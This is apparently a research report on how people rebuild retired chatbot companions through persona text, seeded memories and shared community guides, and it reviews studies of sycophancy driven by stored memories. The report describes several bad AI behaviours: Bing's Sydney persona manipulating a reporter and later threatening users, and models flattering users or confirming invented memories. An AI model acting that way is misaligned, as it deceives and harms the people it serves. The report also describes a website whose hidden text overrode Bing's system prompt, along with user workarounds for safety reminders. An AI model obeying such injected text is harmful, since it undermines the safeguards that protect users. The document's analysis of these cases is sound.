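| A written profile of the blogger's style | 0.502 | 29% |
| Posts, contrasting posts by others, and style statistics | 0.494 | 36% |
| Real posts by different bloggers | 0.626 | 7% |
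| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 30% |

Samples and profiles did about equally well, given margins of error of around 0.02 on the LUAR scores. Every imitation was further from its target than one blogger was from another. The judging model seems unreliable, because it recognised a blogger's own posts only 30% of the time. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also gave models five samples and found that they struggle to imitate everyday writers.

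Imitating another chatbot is probably easier than imitating a person. Sawant found a similarity of 0.753 between texts from two unrelated model families, while texts from either family scored below 0.5 against the human bloggers. A newer model asked to sound like GPT-4o therefore starts much closer to its target. Sawant's main model was also fairly small, and ChatGPT's current models may make better use of examples. But the study doesn't support the idea that a sample file will succeed where a good description has failed. Users with room for both a description and samples lose little by including them.

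### Overshoot

Rob warns that a directive can work too well. Claude Sonnet 4 followed Lani's instructions so closely that it constantly did some things GPT-4o had done only occasionally, "to the point of obnoxiousness". This is one user's observation, but the cause is clear. "Teases me about my coffee" was written to describe something that happened now and then, but as an instruction it doesn't specify how often to do it.

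Sawant's figures show the same effect. Texts written from a style profile displayed 54% of the traits that the judging model had listed as typical of the blogger. The blogger's real posts displayed only 43%, and other people's posts 39%, so the traits hardly distinguish the blogger from anyone else. Sawant treats the 54% as a flaw in the measure, because one model wrote the trait list that the texts followed and another wrote a similar list to check them against. People who rebuild an old model and check each reply against a list of its habits can likewise score a caricature above the original.

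In a hypothetical example, a user looks through 20 saved GPT-4o replies and finds that three opened with a mock newspaper headline, each time after a small piece of good news. The user then writes the instruction "Open with a mock newspaper headline about my day." A model that takes this literally opens all 20 of its next replies that way, including an answer about how long to boil an egg.

Adding "sometimes" has limited effect because the model can count the headlines in the current conversation but usually can't tell how many it has written in others. It does better with a condition it can check in the user's message: "If I share small good news, you may open with a mock headline. Otherwise start with the answer." Headlines should be about as rare in the sample file, perhaps one in seven replies. Users tend to save their favourite replies, and a file of these can exaggerate a character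 as badly as a rule does.

Models also differ in how much correction they need. OpenAI says it uses data from custom instructions to teach its models to adapt "without overdoing it", so some models may exaggerate the same instructions less than others. Default styles differ too. According to OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default, and developers who switch to it should revisit old instructions such as "be concise". An instruction written to shorten a wordy model's replies may make a concise model's replies curt.

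Persona text must also suppress the new model's own habits. Claude and Gemini both began calling Rob "Darling", which Lani had never done. He asked them to stop. The instructions he added for Gemini forbid the word, allow at most two terms of endearment per reply, and list stock romantic phrases to avoid. He could not have anticipated these corrections from GPT-4o's replies, because GPT-4o didn't have the habit.

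### Testing and revising

Rob tests each revision in a new conversation. OpenAI also applies edited custom instructions to existing conversations, but those still contain replies written under the previous version, and the model tends to imitate their style.

TechRadar recommends a more systematic approach of running a familiar prompt through the new model, noting exactly where the reply differs from what the user wants, and adding an instruction to correct it. Anthropic suggests comparing models side by side before the old one is retired. People who missed that chance with GPT-4o in ChatGPT can still compare new replies with saved ones. A single good reply is weak evidence that the instructions work, since the same model with the same instructions can answer the same message differently each time.

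Sfeilden numbers each version of the text and has ChatGPT record what changed, why, what should improve, and whether it did. This lets users undo a bad edit. A new model is a good reason to review the whole text. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ordinary chats moved in October 2026 to GPT-6 Sol on paid plans and GPT-6 Luna on the free and Go plans. Two friends who share the same persona text may therefore be using it with different models.

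OpenAI has also given persona text more influence over its models. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo, an OpenAI executive at the time of GPT-5.1, acknowledged that a personality set in custom instructions used to drift during a conversation, and said the new model would keep to it over many turns. That helps anyone rebuilding a character, but it presumably also makes the model more likely to keep following a badly worded instruction.

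### Anchor phrases

Many users, including most of those Lee and colleagues interviewed, repeat a particular word or phrase to bring the character back, such as a name, a greeting, or a private joke. In *How to Prepare for Chatbot Upgrades*, Besso types "Zai" to recover a preferred tone and calls such a word a "summon phrase". Flamekeptfox asks the companion to choose its own recovery phrase and record it in the archive.

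If the persona text or a saved memory explains one of these phrases, the phrase is an abbreviation for instructions the model already has. "Porch light", for instance, might stand for a slow evening conversation with short replies.

A phrase can affect the reply even when no saved text explains it, because it is part of the input and some kinds of reply fit it better than others. In the OpenAI forum thread *How do your AI companions "come back" in new Chats?*, a commenter says companions seem to return because users write the way they always do with the character, often without noticing, and the model responds in kind. Sawant measured a similar effect. When the opening sentence of a blogger's real post replaced a neutral summary in the prompt, the share of replies that the judging model attributed to the blogger rose from 22% to 50%, although the prompt gave no other information about the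 blogger's style. Some of that increase may come from replies that repeated the blogger's words.

Some users believe a phrase reaches a stable version of the companion inside the model. Interviews can't establish that, and a simpler account can explain what these users describe. A new model with no memory of "porch light" will respond to the phrase's ordinary, cosy associations, and users can mistake that response for recognition.

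### Sydney

Users were trying to bring back a lost chatbot character well before OpenAI retired GPT-4o. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chat mode to its Bing search engine, running on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its system prompt used the internal code name Sydney, and the public adopted that name for the chat mode's emotional, argumentative and sometimes threatening character. In a two-hour conversation, Sydney told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and insisted that he did not love his spouse.

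Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and made Bing end any conversation in which a user asked about its feelings. It also changed the system prompt to make the model refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. Microsoft explained that long sessions could confuse the model and give its answers a tone the company had not intended. It later raised the limit to 30 turns.

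Many users were furious, and some said Microsoft had "lobotomized" Sydney. Some kept bringing the character back with special prompts and web searches. Cristiano Giardina built a website, Bring Sydney Back, whose text overrode Microsoft's system prompt when Bing read the page. In February 2024, prompts of this kind led the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, to threaten users and encourage suicide. Many people recognised Sydney in the replies, which Microsoft said resulted from deliberate attempts to bypass its safety filters. Nobody appears to have recorded how often such attempts failed.

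These users had an advantage over GPT-4o's admirers in ChatGPT because they could still use the model that had produced Sydney, although under new restrictions. Microsoft removed the last setting that gave access to it on 6 August 2024.

Four days earlier, a Twitter user known as xlr8harder had shown a different model, Llama 3.1 405B, producing a rant about Roose in Sydney's style. Meta had published the model's weights, and this was the base version, which continues text and which Meta had not trained to behave as an assistant. Sydney's conversations had been in the news for more than a year by then, so Llama had probably learned the voice from published transcripts. Conversations with a private companion aren't public, so the user has to supply the transcripts.

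## Loading memories and past conversations

Persona text describes how a character talks, but it usually leaves out most of what the character and the user have talked about. In memory seeding, the user gives a new model saved facts, summaries or old conversations so that it treats them as shared history.

Rob suggests a quick test of whether a companion needs its memories and past conversations loaded. The user switches off every memory feature, loads only the custom instructions and chats as usual. If the replies become generic or show little understanding of the user, the history matters. People who mainly miss a tone of voice may be able to skip this step.

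### From export to upload

The user first has to get the old memories out. ChatGPT lists them under the personalisation settings, and the user can copy them into a document. Rob's other method is to ask ChatGPT, in a new conversation, to repeat its saved memories word for word. Copying the list is safer, since a model can shorten or reword what it repeats.

ChatGPT can also draw on sources outside the list. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, these can include past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and memory does not retain every detail. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer way of synthesising these memories, which OpenAI developed partly because old memories went out of date or contained errors. Up-to-date memories suit most people, but someone rebuilding an old character may want the details that an update drops.

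Some users therefore keep their own records. *Rob and Lani's Guide to Maintaining Journaled Memories For Your AI Companion* describes a journal of important moments, facts about Rob and insights from the companion, which Rob keeps separate from any company's automatic memory. *Building Your External Memory System*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes using a single file in JSON, a text format with labelled and nested fields, and carrying it from one service to another. The labels make the file easier to edit, but it is unclear whether they also help the model, which receives the file as text either way.

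Once style preferences are in the persona text, the other memories need sorting. Rob divides them between history files and a file of miscellaneous facts. One miscellaneous entry lets Lani be smug about having correctly identified the subject of a poem while Rob kept insisting that the answer was wrong.

Long conversations need to be summarised, but a summary preserves what happened better than how the companion said it, so it can't replace samples of old replies. A summary can also preserve the old model's opinions. For example, it could say that the user "quit a stifling job to follow a dream" when another summary of the same week could say they "quit a job without another lined up". A new model that receives only the first version starts with a more flattering account.

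Finally, the user uploads the files to a project and adds an instruction to consult them. Rob's version requires the model to check the current conversation and then the project files before answering any question about shared history. Rob reports that Claude sometimes skips the files, in which case he asks it to read them again or starts a new conversation.

### Text in the context and text found by search

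A service can include the full text of short files in the model's context, which is the text the model receives with each message. For longer files, it usually uses retrieval, in which software splits the files into passages, looks for the ones closest in meaning to the newest message, and adds only those to the context.

Claude switches a project to retrieval once the files pass a threshold, which Rob puts at around 3–6% of capacity. He finds that replies then lose depth, because retrieval limits the number of excerpts and files that one prompt can draw on, but it uses less of a subscriber's allowance.

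Retrieval also loses detail because it is much worse at finding habits, which show only across many passages, than facts stated in a single passage, such as the name of the user's sister. Suppose that in 40 of 300 archived conversations, the old companion met bad news with a terrible pun before offering help. A model with all 300 conversations in its context could pick up the habit. With retrieval, a message about a broken-down car brings back three passages about cars, and perhaps none of them contains a pun. For reproducing a habit, one line of summary that is always in the context may be more useful than the whole archive.

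Companies also change how their own memory features work. According to AI Engineer, the version of Claude's memory that the writer Khemani studied in 2025 started every conversation with no personal information and searched old chats only when the model triggered a search. In September 2025, Anthropic added running summaries for Team plans. The same archive can therefore produce a rather different companion after an update.

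When retrieval fails, the model may invent the missing history. Rob gave Grok 500 KB of text files, roughly the length of a novel, and Lani then made up answers to almost every question about their past. Small files that fitted in the context worked fine.

Giving a model real memories can also make it more likely to confirm false ones. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked models about plausible events that had never happened and scored how well they resisted confirming them, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini scored 68 without memory, 27 with simple retrieval, and 22 or 23 with three more elaborate memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 without memory and 16 with retrieval. So if a companion agrees that it remembers the night it and its user named their boat, that doesn't show that the memory files loaded. Asking about a boat that never existed is a better check.

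### Agreement without an instruction to flatter

Researchers have found that a file of shared history can make a model more agreeable, even if the file contains no request for praise. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and on what the memories are about.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 38 American students, who each asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini about 90 of their own everyday questions over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. In one, the person had refused to watch *The Sound of Music* with a friend's family. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human raters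 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's conversations in its context, and with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences drawn from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
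| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The striking figures in the last column do not measure the effect of memory alone, because with each profile the researchers also instructed the model to identify the user's main personality traits and use them in its reply. A model can easily misinterpret this as an instruction to flatter when the user has just asked "Was I wrong?" Jain and colleagues themselves suggest that instructions to personalise may matter more than the information about the user.

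The raw conversations are a fairer test, and they had a small effect on most of the models. Part of that effect was unrelated to the user, because sycophancy also rose when the researchers filled the context with unrelated, machine-written chats of the same length. It rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. After subtracting those increases, the students' own history added little in GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini. It added 10 points in Llama, but that figure is unreliable because the model produced gibberish with many of the long contexts and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

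GPT-5.1 is the most relevant model here because OpenAI offered it to users who missed GPT-4o's warmth. Two weeks of history did not make it significantly more sycophantic in either form, but it still sided with the person in the wrong 41% of the time.

### A matching profile and social context

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of knowing about the user from the effect of having any personal conversation in the context. They started from 953 invented users with long chat histories and wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with one particular user. Agreement counted against a model only where it should have corrected or questioned something. Fourteen models answered the same messages with different kinds of text earlier in the context.

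| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same user | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| About 32,000 tokens of chat that included an invented user's conversations, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| About 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding questions | −1.45 points |
| Matching profile, then the maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 points |
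| Matching profile, then that user's conversations | +3.53 points |

The matching profile had by far the largest effect. The result for the mismatched profile shows that the profile has to describe the person whose claim the model is assessing. Personal conversation had a smaller effect of its own, even when it came from a different invented user, so a chatty, personal context seems to encourage agreement slightly, whatever facts it contains.

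The matching profile raised agreement in every model, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, so the average of 7 points is a poor guide to what a given user will see. The effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. A short summary that the service supplies close to each new message should therefore encourage more agreement than the same summary at the top of a very long chat.

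Bhattacharjee and colleagues subtracted what each model did without a profile, so their comparison is a better guide to what a profile adds than *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which seems at first to contradict the finding about matching. In 57.8% of that paper's cases of sycophancy, at least three-quarters of the user profiles produced sycophancy on the same question, and only 5.5% of cases were specific to a few profiles. But a model that is sycophantic on a question with almost any profile may well be sycophantic on it without one.

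### When the memory contains the belief

The effects are much larger when a saved memory states the belief in question. For *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 test cases, 200 of them about sycophancy. Each has between 4 and 16 saved memories, some about the user's beliefs or identity, followed by a question that calls for an objective answer. The researchers put the memories into the system prompt and had each of 18 models answer three times. A model failed a case if any of its three answers was sycophantic.

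The median failure rate was 97.8%. GPT-4o failed 88% of the cases, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 59%. On a single attempt, which is closer to what a user would experience, GPT-4o failed 69.5% and GPT-5.2 failed 36%.

The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates do not estimate how often memory misleads people in ordinary use. When the researchers replaced the memories with those from other cases, failures on a subset of 50 cases fell to between 6% and 42%, depending on the model. With no memories, five models failed about 30% of the time on average. So the specific memories caused most of the failures, as one would expect from the results with matching profiles.

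In a separate set of 100 cases where memory should have helped, GPT-4o failed to use it properly 53% of the time, against 23% for GPT-5.2. Some of GPT-4o's restraint may therefore have been a failure to use memory. A successor that makes better use of a seeded file will recall more of the shared history but also have more opportunities to defer to what the file says about the user.

Retrieval can reduce the problem, but it can also keep out helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues let memories through only if they were similar enough in meaning to the question. Raising the similarity threshold from 0% to 60% cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Someone rebuilding a companion would hardly accept this tradeoff, since the companion would remember almost nothing.

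Ordinary retrieval gives no such protection. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions after conversations in which the user had mentioned something misleading, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. They compared models with no memory, with the full past dialogue in the context, and with simple retrieval.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no memory | Full dialogue | Simple retrieval |
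|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.4% | 44.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.7% | 32.7% | 37.7% |

Retrieval did slightly worse than the full dialogue on both models, plausibly because search returns the passage containing the mistaken belief, which is close in meaning to the question, and leaves out much of the surrounding conversation. So a user who relies on retrieval can lose the old companion's habits and still get extra agreement. Better search alone would not fix this, because for three of the memory systems tested on Qwen3-8B, 61–62% of all errors occurred when the system found the relevant memory but the model used it badly.

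### How a passing remark becomes a fact

Those experiments supplied the memories or the conversations ready-made. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied models that write their own notes. They ran 1,600 tasks on each of 16 models, using two programs that let a model save notes between conversations. In the first conversation, a user makes a questionable claim. The second contains three neutral questions, and only the notes carry over.

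In one task, a user says that throwing belongings away is never right and favours a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The model saves this as a preference. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for a client, without mentioning the method, the model advises the client to catalogue every item.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the model had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Part of that gap may arise because models are more likely to save claims they have already accepted. But comparing runs of the same task only narrows the gap from 32.5 to 28.4 points, so the saved notes probably account for much of it.

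In 38.8% of runs, the model's note also gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording an opinion as a settled fact about the user's life. In 25%, the note omitted any sign that the claim came from the user. Memories exported from an old model may include overstated claims like these, and the new model cannot recover how tentative the original remarks were, so it is worth reading the list before uploading it.

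How a claim was presented also mattered. Mao and colleagues phrased the same claims either as passing opinions or as notes the user had written to be remembered. The notes are the closest any of these experiments comes to memory seeding. In one of the two programs, models saved 74% of the notes and 23% of the opinions, and later answers sided with the user in 68% of runs with notes and 43% of runs with opinions.

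Newer models did much better overall. In the same program, GPT-5.5 relied on the claim in 70.8% of runs, while GPT-6 Sol, which now runs ordinary chats on ChatGPT's paid plans, did so in 15.2%. The newest models from four companies still failed more often with a saved claim (40.8% of runs) than without one (16.8%).

### How companion archives differ

None of these studies used memories that people had written or selected to restore an old model. Jain's students asked about coursework, recipes and travel. The other memories were mostly synthetic, and Pulipaka and colleagues kept the ones that caused problems. A real companion archive may hold months of affectionate replies from GPT-4o, and its owner has probably kept their favourites.

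Loading an archive of GPT-4o's replies could make a new model more sycophantic, because the archive is likely to contain plenty of support for the user's views. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares memories of conversations in which the assistant supported a user's mistaken view with memories of ones in which it criticised that view. With Zep, a commercial memory system, later sycophancy on moral questions was 24.8% after the supportive conversations and 15.7% after the critical ones. Zep had evidently stored some of the assistant's attitude as well as the user's claims.

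On the other hand, much of any archive consists of pets' names, birthdays and holiday plans, which give a model nothing to agree with. Some entries may even encourage disagreement. In *Recalling Too Well*, sycophancy fell sharply when the stored conversation included the user admitting the mistake, and Rob's entry about the poem is such an admission. A user who wants the old companion without its flattery could reasonably keep more memories like that one.

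The experiments also measure agreement with particular claims, so they can't show whether a seeded model sounds like GPT-4o or is as sycophantic as GPT-4o was with the same person. To find out, researchers would need volunteers' real GPT-4o archives. They could ask a current model the same questions with and without each archive, add no persona text, and compare its answers with those GPT-4o gave at the time.

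## How communities test, improve and pass on their methods

A user working alone usually has one companion, limited time and no easy way to tell whether a disappointing result comes from the instructions or the new model. A community can try many more variations, compare failures across services and write down what seemed to help. It can also start again when the old instructions stop working on the next model, and this ability may matter more than any single technique.

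### Guides, converters and help for beginners

Community guides often have version numbers. flamekeptfox published version 1.0.0 of the framework for describing a companion on 1 February 2026, twelve days before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, and version 1.1 on 11 March. The framework came from flamekeptfox's work helping a friend recover a lost AI partner. Readers may adapt it for non-commercial use, and flamekeptfox asks them to report what worked and what didn't. Guide writers also borrow from one another. flamekeptfox credits Weathergirl with the idea of asking a companion that always stays in character to drop the role before describing itself.

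The framework also prepares users for failure. It has a table for recording what works and what breaks on each service, a space for instructions that a friend could follow to restart the companion, and a troubleshooting section. For example, if one of a user's companions picks up phrases from another, the advice is to point this out and ask the first companion for its own version.

Much less testing is documented. flamekeptfox lists two trials, both successful and both on the same platform with GPT-5.1. A method that failed half the time would pass both trials one time in four. flamekeptfox also notes that the original companion approved each time, but this adds little evidence because a model tends to give the answer a user is plainly hoping for.

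Revision works better for keeping track of what each service can do. In *Rob and Lani's Companion / ChatGPT Migration Guide v1.2*, Rob (SuddenFrosting951) warned that Claude's memory was not yet available for personal accounts and that Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, had no custom instructions. Version 1.8 omits both warnings and adds other users' reports that Le Chat could retrieve only the last 20 turns of a conversation. Rob had already found Le Chat terrible at reading Lani's files, and it had mistaken their dog for a cat. Sharing such failures saves readers time and money, since Rob expects anyone testing a companion on Claude to need at least a month's paid subscription.

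Guides also go out of date, and beginners can't always tell. *The Invisible Weight of Migration* describes months of tears and failure, which the writer blames partly on an old guide and partly on incorrect software documentation. The writer is relieved whenever a newcomer avoids the same experience. But the writer has also heard from people who gave up, and from others whose companions still become incoherent at times after a move that seemed successful.

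Some members have automated the work. *AI Exodus* (2026), a free tool by Marta and Cass, converts an exported ChatGPT history into persona text, memory files and "skills". It uses Claude to go through the conversations in five passes, which take 15 to 60 minutes. A skill describes how the old companion behaved in a particular situation, for example that it used short sentences and asked no questions when the user was spiralling. Tying a habit to a situation should make the new model less likely to exaggerate the habit.

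Marta and Cass advise users to correct the results by hand and report no comparison between a rebuilt companion and the old one. They also promise that the data never leaves the user's machine during analysis. This is hard to reconcile with running the analysis on a Claude subscription, because the text has to be sent to Anthropic for Claude to process it.

Beginners who ask for help in public get advice of very mixed quality. In the OpenAI forum thread *How do your AI companions "come back" in new Chats?*, a user asked why a companion could no longer enter new chats after an update in late April 2025. One person explained that a new chat starts without the old messages, and recommended custom instructions and saved memories. Another described a summoning ritual with a password, and a third called a companion demonic and advised prayer.

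The users in that thread could not easily tell from the results which advice worked. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, so anyone who tried a ritual that week might have seen the old companion return soon afterwards even if the ritual had no effect.

### The Toronto study

Lee and colleagues at the University of Toronto have done the most detailed research on how these communities deal with model changes. Between October and December 2025, they collected 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, gathered 43 usable survey responses and conducted 13 interviews. The forum has over 75,000 members, and most of their companions run on ChatGPT.

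Software grouped the threads, each made up of a post and its comments, by topic.

| Group of topics | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Photos, introductions, songs and celebrations | 893 | 45% |
| Relationship experiences and reactions to outsiders | 439 | 22% |
| Technical practices and advice | 385 | 19% |
| Reactions to model changes and limitations | 283 | 14% |

Lee and colleagues combine the last two rows and report that 33.4% of discussions concerned model changes or ways to mitigate their effects. This percentage leaves out 464 threads that the software could not assign to a topic. It also covers much more than methods for rebuilding a companion. The technical group includes 156 threads comparing models or discussing a move to another service, and 64 about voice mode and general workflows. Only 165 threads, roughly one in twelve, are about memory, instructions, backups or recovery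 guides. Some advice must also appear in comments on threads about other topics, so the true share is probably higher than one in twelve, though certainly lower than a third.

The researchers also measured how the forum's tone changed after GPT-5's release in August 2025. They scored each day's text with a dictionary that rates words from 0 to 1 for pleasantness and for a sense of control. Pleasantness had been rising by 0.00017 a day before the release and fell by 0.00033 a day after it. The sense of control also went from rising to falling. Neither dropped much immediately.

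This decline is slow, about 0.03 points of pleasantness over 100 days. GPT-5 may not have caused all of it, because OpenAI began moving sensitive messages to other models in September, and threads about that rerouting were the gloomiest of any topic. The topics people posted about changed more clearly. The share of posts about photos and other creative work fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, while the share reacting to model changes rose by 0.85. Technical discussion also grew.

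Threads offering customisation and recovery guides used more pleasant language than the rest of the forum and scored higher for a sense of control. There were only 22 such threads, but it makes sense that people feel better while fixing a problem than while describing it.

The survey covered "steering", which means deliberately changing, correcting or restoring a companion's behaviour, for example by editing its instructions. Respondents tended to report steering more after they joined a community or after a harmful model update. Both results were statistically significant, but the sample was small. The researchers received 502 responses, of which 80 remained after they removed spam, and they kept the 43 they judged plausible and coherent.

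Joining a community may well lead people to steer more, since that is where they find the guides. But people often look for a community because an update has just spoiled their companion, and they would have steered more anyway. The survey cannot separate the two explanations. Respondents thought the community had less influence on their relationship than they themselves, the companion or the AI company had.

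The interviews make the first explanation more believable. Participants trying to recover a companion said they used ideas from online communities and suggestions from the companions themselves. One participant had built AI companions for other people. Forums make this kind of skill available to members who lack it.

### What the most popular posts contain

*My Boyfriend is AI*, by Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers an earlier period of the same forum. It analyses the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, when the forum had about 27,000 members.

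About 17% of these posts were about coping with model updates and loss. Preservation strategies made up 22% of that group, or about 56 posts (3.7% of the total). Guidance on using ChatGPT and moving between platforms made up 27% of another group, or about 75 posts (5% of the total).

The 3.7% figure may be too high, because the researchers may have described one set of posts in two ways. They give the same share, 22.22%, for posts about preservation and posts about a companion's personality drifting, and the shares within the group add up to 100% only if these two categories are counted as one. If so, some of the 56 posts complain of drift without offering a remedy.

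One popular post recommended keeping logs or PDFs of important conversations, building a custom GPT, retelling the shared story and inventing a small daily ritual. The ritual can't affect the model unless the user types it, but it may comfort the user either way.

Members wanted reassurance more often than technical help. In a separate classification, 28.5% of posts sought the community's validation, 18.6% offered help to others, and 5.8% cited a need for technical support as a reason for taking part. Claude Sonnet 4 assigned these labels, and their agreement with a second model's labels was only moderate, so small differences between categories mean little.

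The figures from the two studies can't show whether methods became a bigger topic over time, because Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked only at top-ranked posts, while Lee and colleagues also included recent ones and grouped whole threads. Both studies also ended before GPT-4o's final retirement, when demand for guides was probably greatest.

Technical discussion is common in other companion forums too. *Me and My Bot* (2026) cites a study by Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi of over 3,300 posts from 24 subreddits, which found that people wrote less about romantic experience than about the technical and institutional conditions that allowed or restricted it. The #keep4o posts that Wu studied rarely discussed alternatives, but members of companion forums still need another model to talk to as soon as theirs is retired.

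### A simple model of pooled attempts

A short calculation shows how much sharing could help. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing a method that works. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. If an attempt takes ten minutes, 300 of them would take one person 50 hours, but 300 members could share them and spend only ten minutes each. Whoever succeeds can post the method, and everyone else can then copy it with almost no effort.

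Methods also stop working when a developer changes the model or the software around it. If a method lasts L days on average and finding a replacement takes S days, a working method exists for this share of the time:

L / (L + S)

With L = 60 and S = 5, the share is 92%. A community whose members made 20 attempts a day would need five days on average, compared with 100 days for one person making one attempt a day.

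| How long a method lasts | Community (5 days to replace it) | Lone user (100 days to replace it) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 92% | 38% |
| 15 days | 75% | 13% |
| 5 days | 50% | 5% |

In this model, frequent changes by a developer affect lone users far more than organised ones. The developer would have to break each method about every five days to reduce the community's figure to half, and nobody could build a stable product that way.

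### Testing the assumptions

Real attempts aren't independent, because members read the same guides, borrow from one another and use the same few models. If the 300 attempts are really 30 ideas, each tried ten times in nearly the same form, the chance that at least one works falls from 95% to 26%.

The attempts may also share an obstacle. Suppose there is a 50% chance that retraining has made the old behaviour impossible to restore with any text, and that otherwise each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 300 attempts works is now about 50%, and another 3,000 attempts would hardly raise it.

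Success is also a matter of degree. Rob tells readers that a companion on a new model can come close but will never be identical, and two people may disagree about whether close is good enough. Since replies vary from one conversation to the next, a useless method can look good by luck. If people try 300 methods, of which three work, and 5% of the useless ones appear to succeed, there will be about 15 false successes and three real ones. A beginner who picks one of these 18 methods at random has a one-in-six chance of getting one that works.

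Repeating the tests would remove most of the false successes. If two other members tried each recommended method in new conversations, fewer than one in 100 of the useless methods would pass both times, provided the testers judged independently and didn't share the first person's hopes. A community may gain more from repeating tests than from collecting more ideas. The guides encourage feedback but report few repeated tests and no blind comparisons, in which the judge doesn't know which version wrote a reply.

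General instructions, such as a request for warmer and less formal replies, take almost no effort to copy. Rebuilding a particular companion takes more work, because even with a guide, each user has to collect the old conversations, write the persona text and test it. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, one grieving member knew that others had moved their companions to GPT-5 but thought it "almost impossible" in their own case.

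Developers can also read public guides, and could use them to test a new model or train it to respond differently. They have little reason to do so when a method only restores warmth, so such a method may last until the next model arrives. A method for avoiding safety responses would probably stop working sooner, so a single average lifespan for both would be misleading. Neither flamekeptfox nor Rob blames a broken method on a developer who had read about it.

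Some members keep methods out of public guides. In version 1.2, Rob (SuddenFrosting951) said he had a workaround for the reminders that Claude received in long conversations, but offered the details only by private message on Reddit. The note is gone from version 1.8. He doesn't explain either decision, so it is unclear whether he was hiding the workaround from Anthropic.

### Rules and disagreements

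Members disagree about how much anyone should shape a companion. Some write its personality themselves, while others prefer to discover it through conversation. Respondents to the Toronto survey leaned towards letting the companion's character emerge over time. Lee and colleagues grouped them by high, mixed or low openness to steering, but 43 respondents are too few to show how common each attitude is.

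Users who are reluctant to steer a companion sometimes do so after a bad update. One interviewee encouraged their companion to define its own identity and hesitated to control its behaviour, but still took it to Claude as well as ChatGPT.

Users also disagree about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Another interviewee said, "I wouldn't do jailbreaks or anything like that," and compared them to hacking the companion. Yet the same person described a prompt that Lee and colleagues class as an instruction meant to keep safety responses from triggering. People evidently differ on what counts as a jailbreak, and a community that opposes jailbreaks may still pass on text that weakens a safety change.

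Some members didn't want the old behaviour back. One survey respondent welcomed a companion who was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic" on GPT-5, and another much preferred its less overblown manner. In the MIT sample, 1.9% of posts warned others about risks.

Users clash more openly over whether companions have any inner life. An interviewee described "two camps", one that regards a companion as a machine reflecting what the user puts in, and one that suspects there is a little more to it. People who raise the second possibility on Reddit often receive abuse. The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI ban the subject, saying it "tends to derail what the community is about". They and the moderators of another forum also had the researchers drop survey questions about whether companions have feelings or awareness. Most of the 28 people who answered those questions came from a Discord server.

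r/MyBoyfriendIsAI also requires posts to be at least 95% human-written, except in designated threads. Together, the two rules probably affect which methods spread. They leave less room for posts in which a companion explains why it disappeared and how to summon it, and more for advice about settings and files. Members who find that approach too mechanical can go elsewhere and write different guides.

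Harassment pushes people out of public forums as well. Reactions to outsiders were the second-largest topic in the Toronto data, with 330 threads. As public attention grew, interviewees tended to prefer private or invitation-only groups, including Discord servers, because they expected less trolling there. Lee and colleagues do not report that members moved to hide their methods from developers.

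A private group might keep a method working for longer, but it has fewer people to find the next one. In the illustrative model, a server with a quarter of the community's members makes five attempts a day and needs 20 days to replace a broken method. Its methods would have to last 240 days instead of 60 for members to have a working one 92% of the time. Beginners outside the server don't benefit from its methods, and the public guides they find may be old ones that the most experienced members no longer correct.

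## Moving the character to another company's model

Some users give up on a company's newer models and port the character, copying its persona text and memory files into another company's service. Users who stay may still have to move the character to a new model. OpenAI had offered GPT-5.1 to people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, but removed that model too from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after removing GPT-4o.

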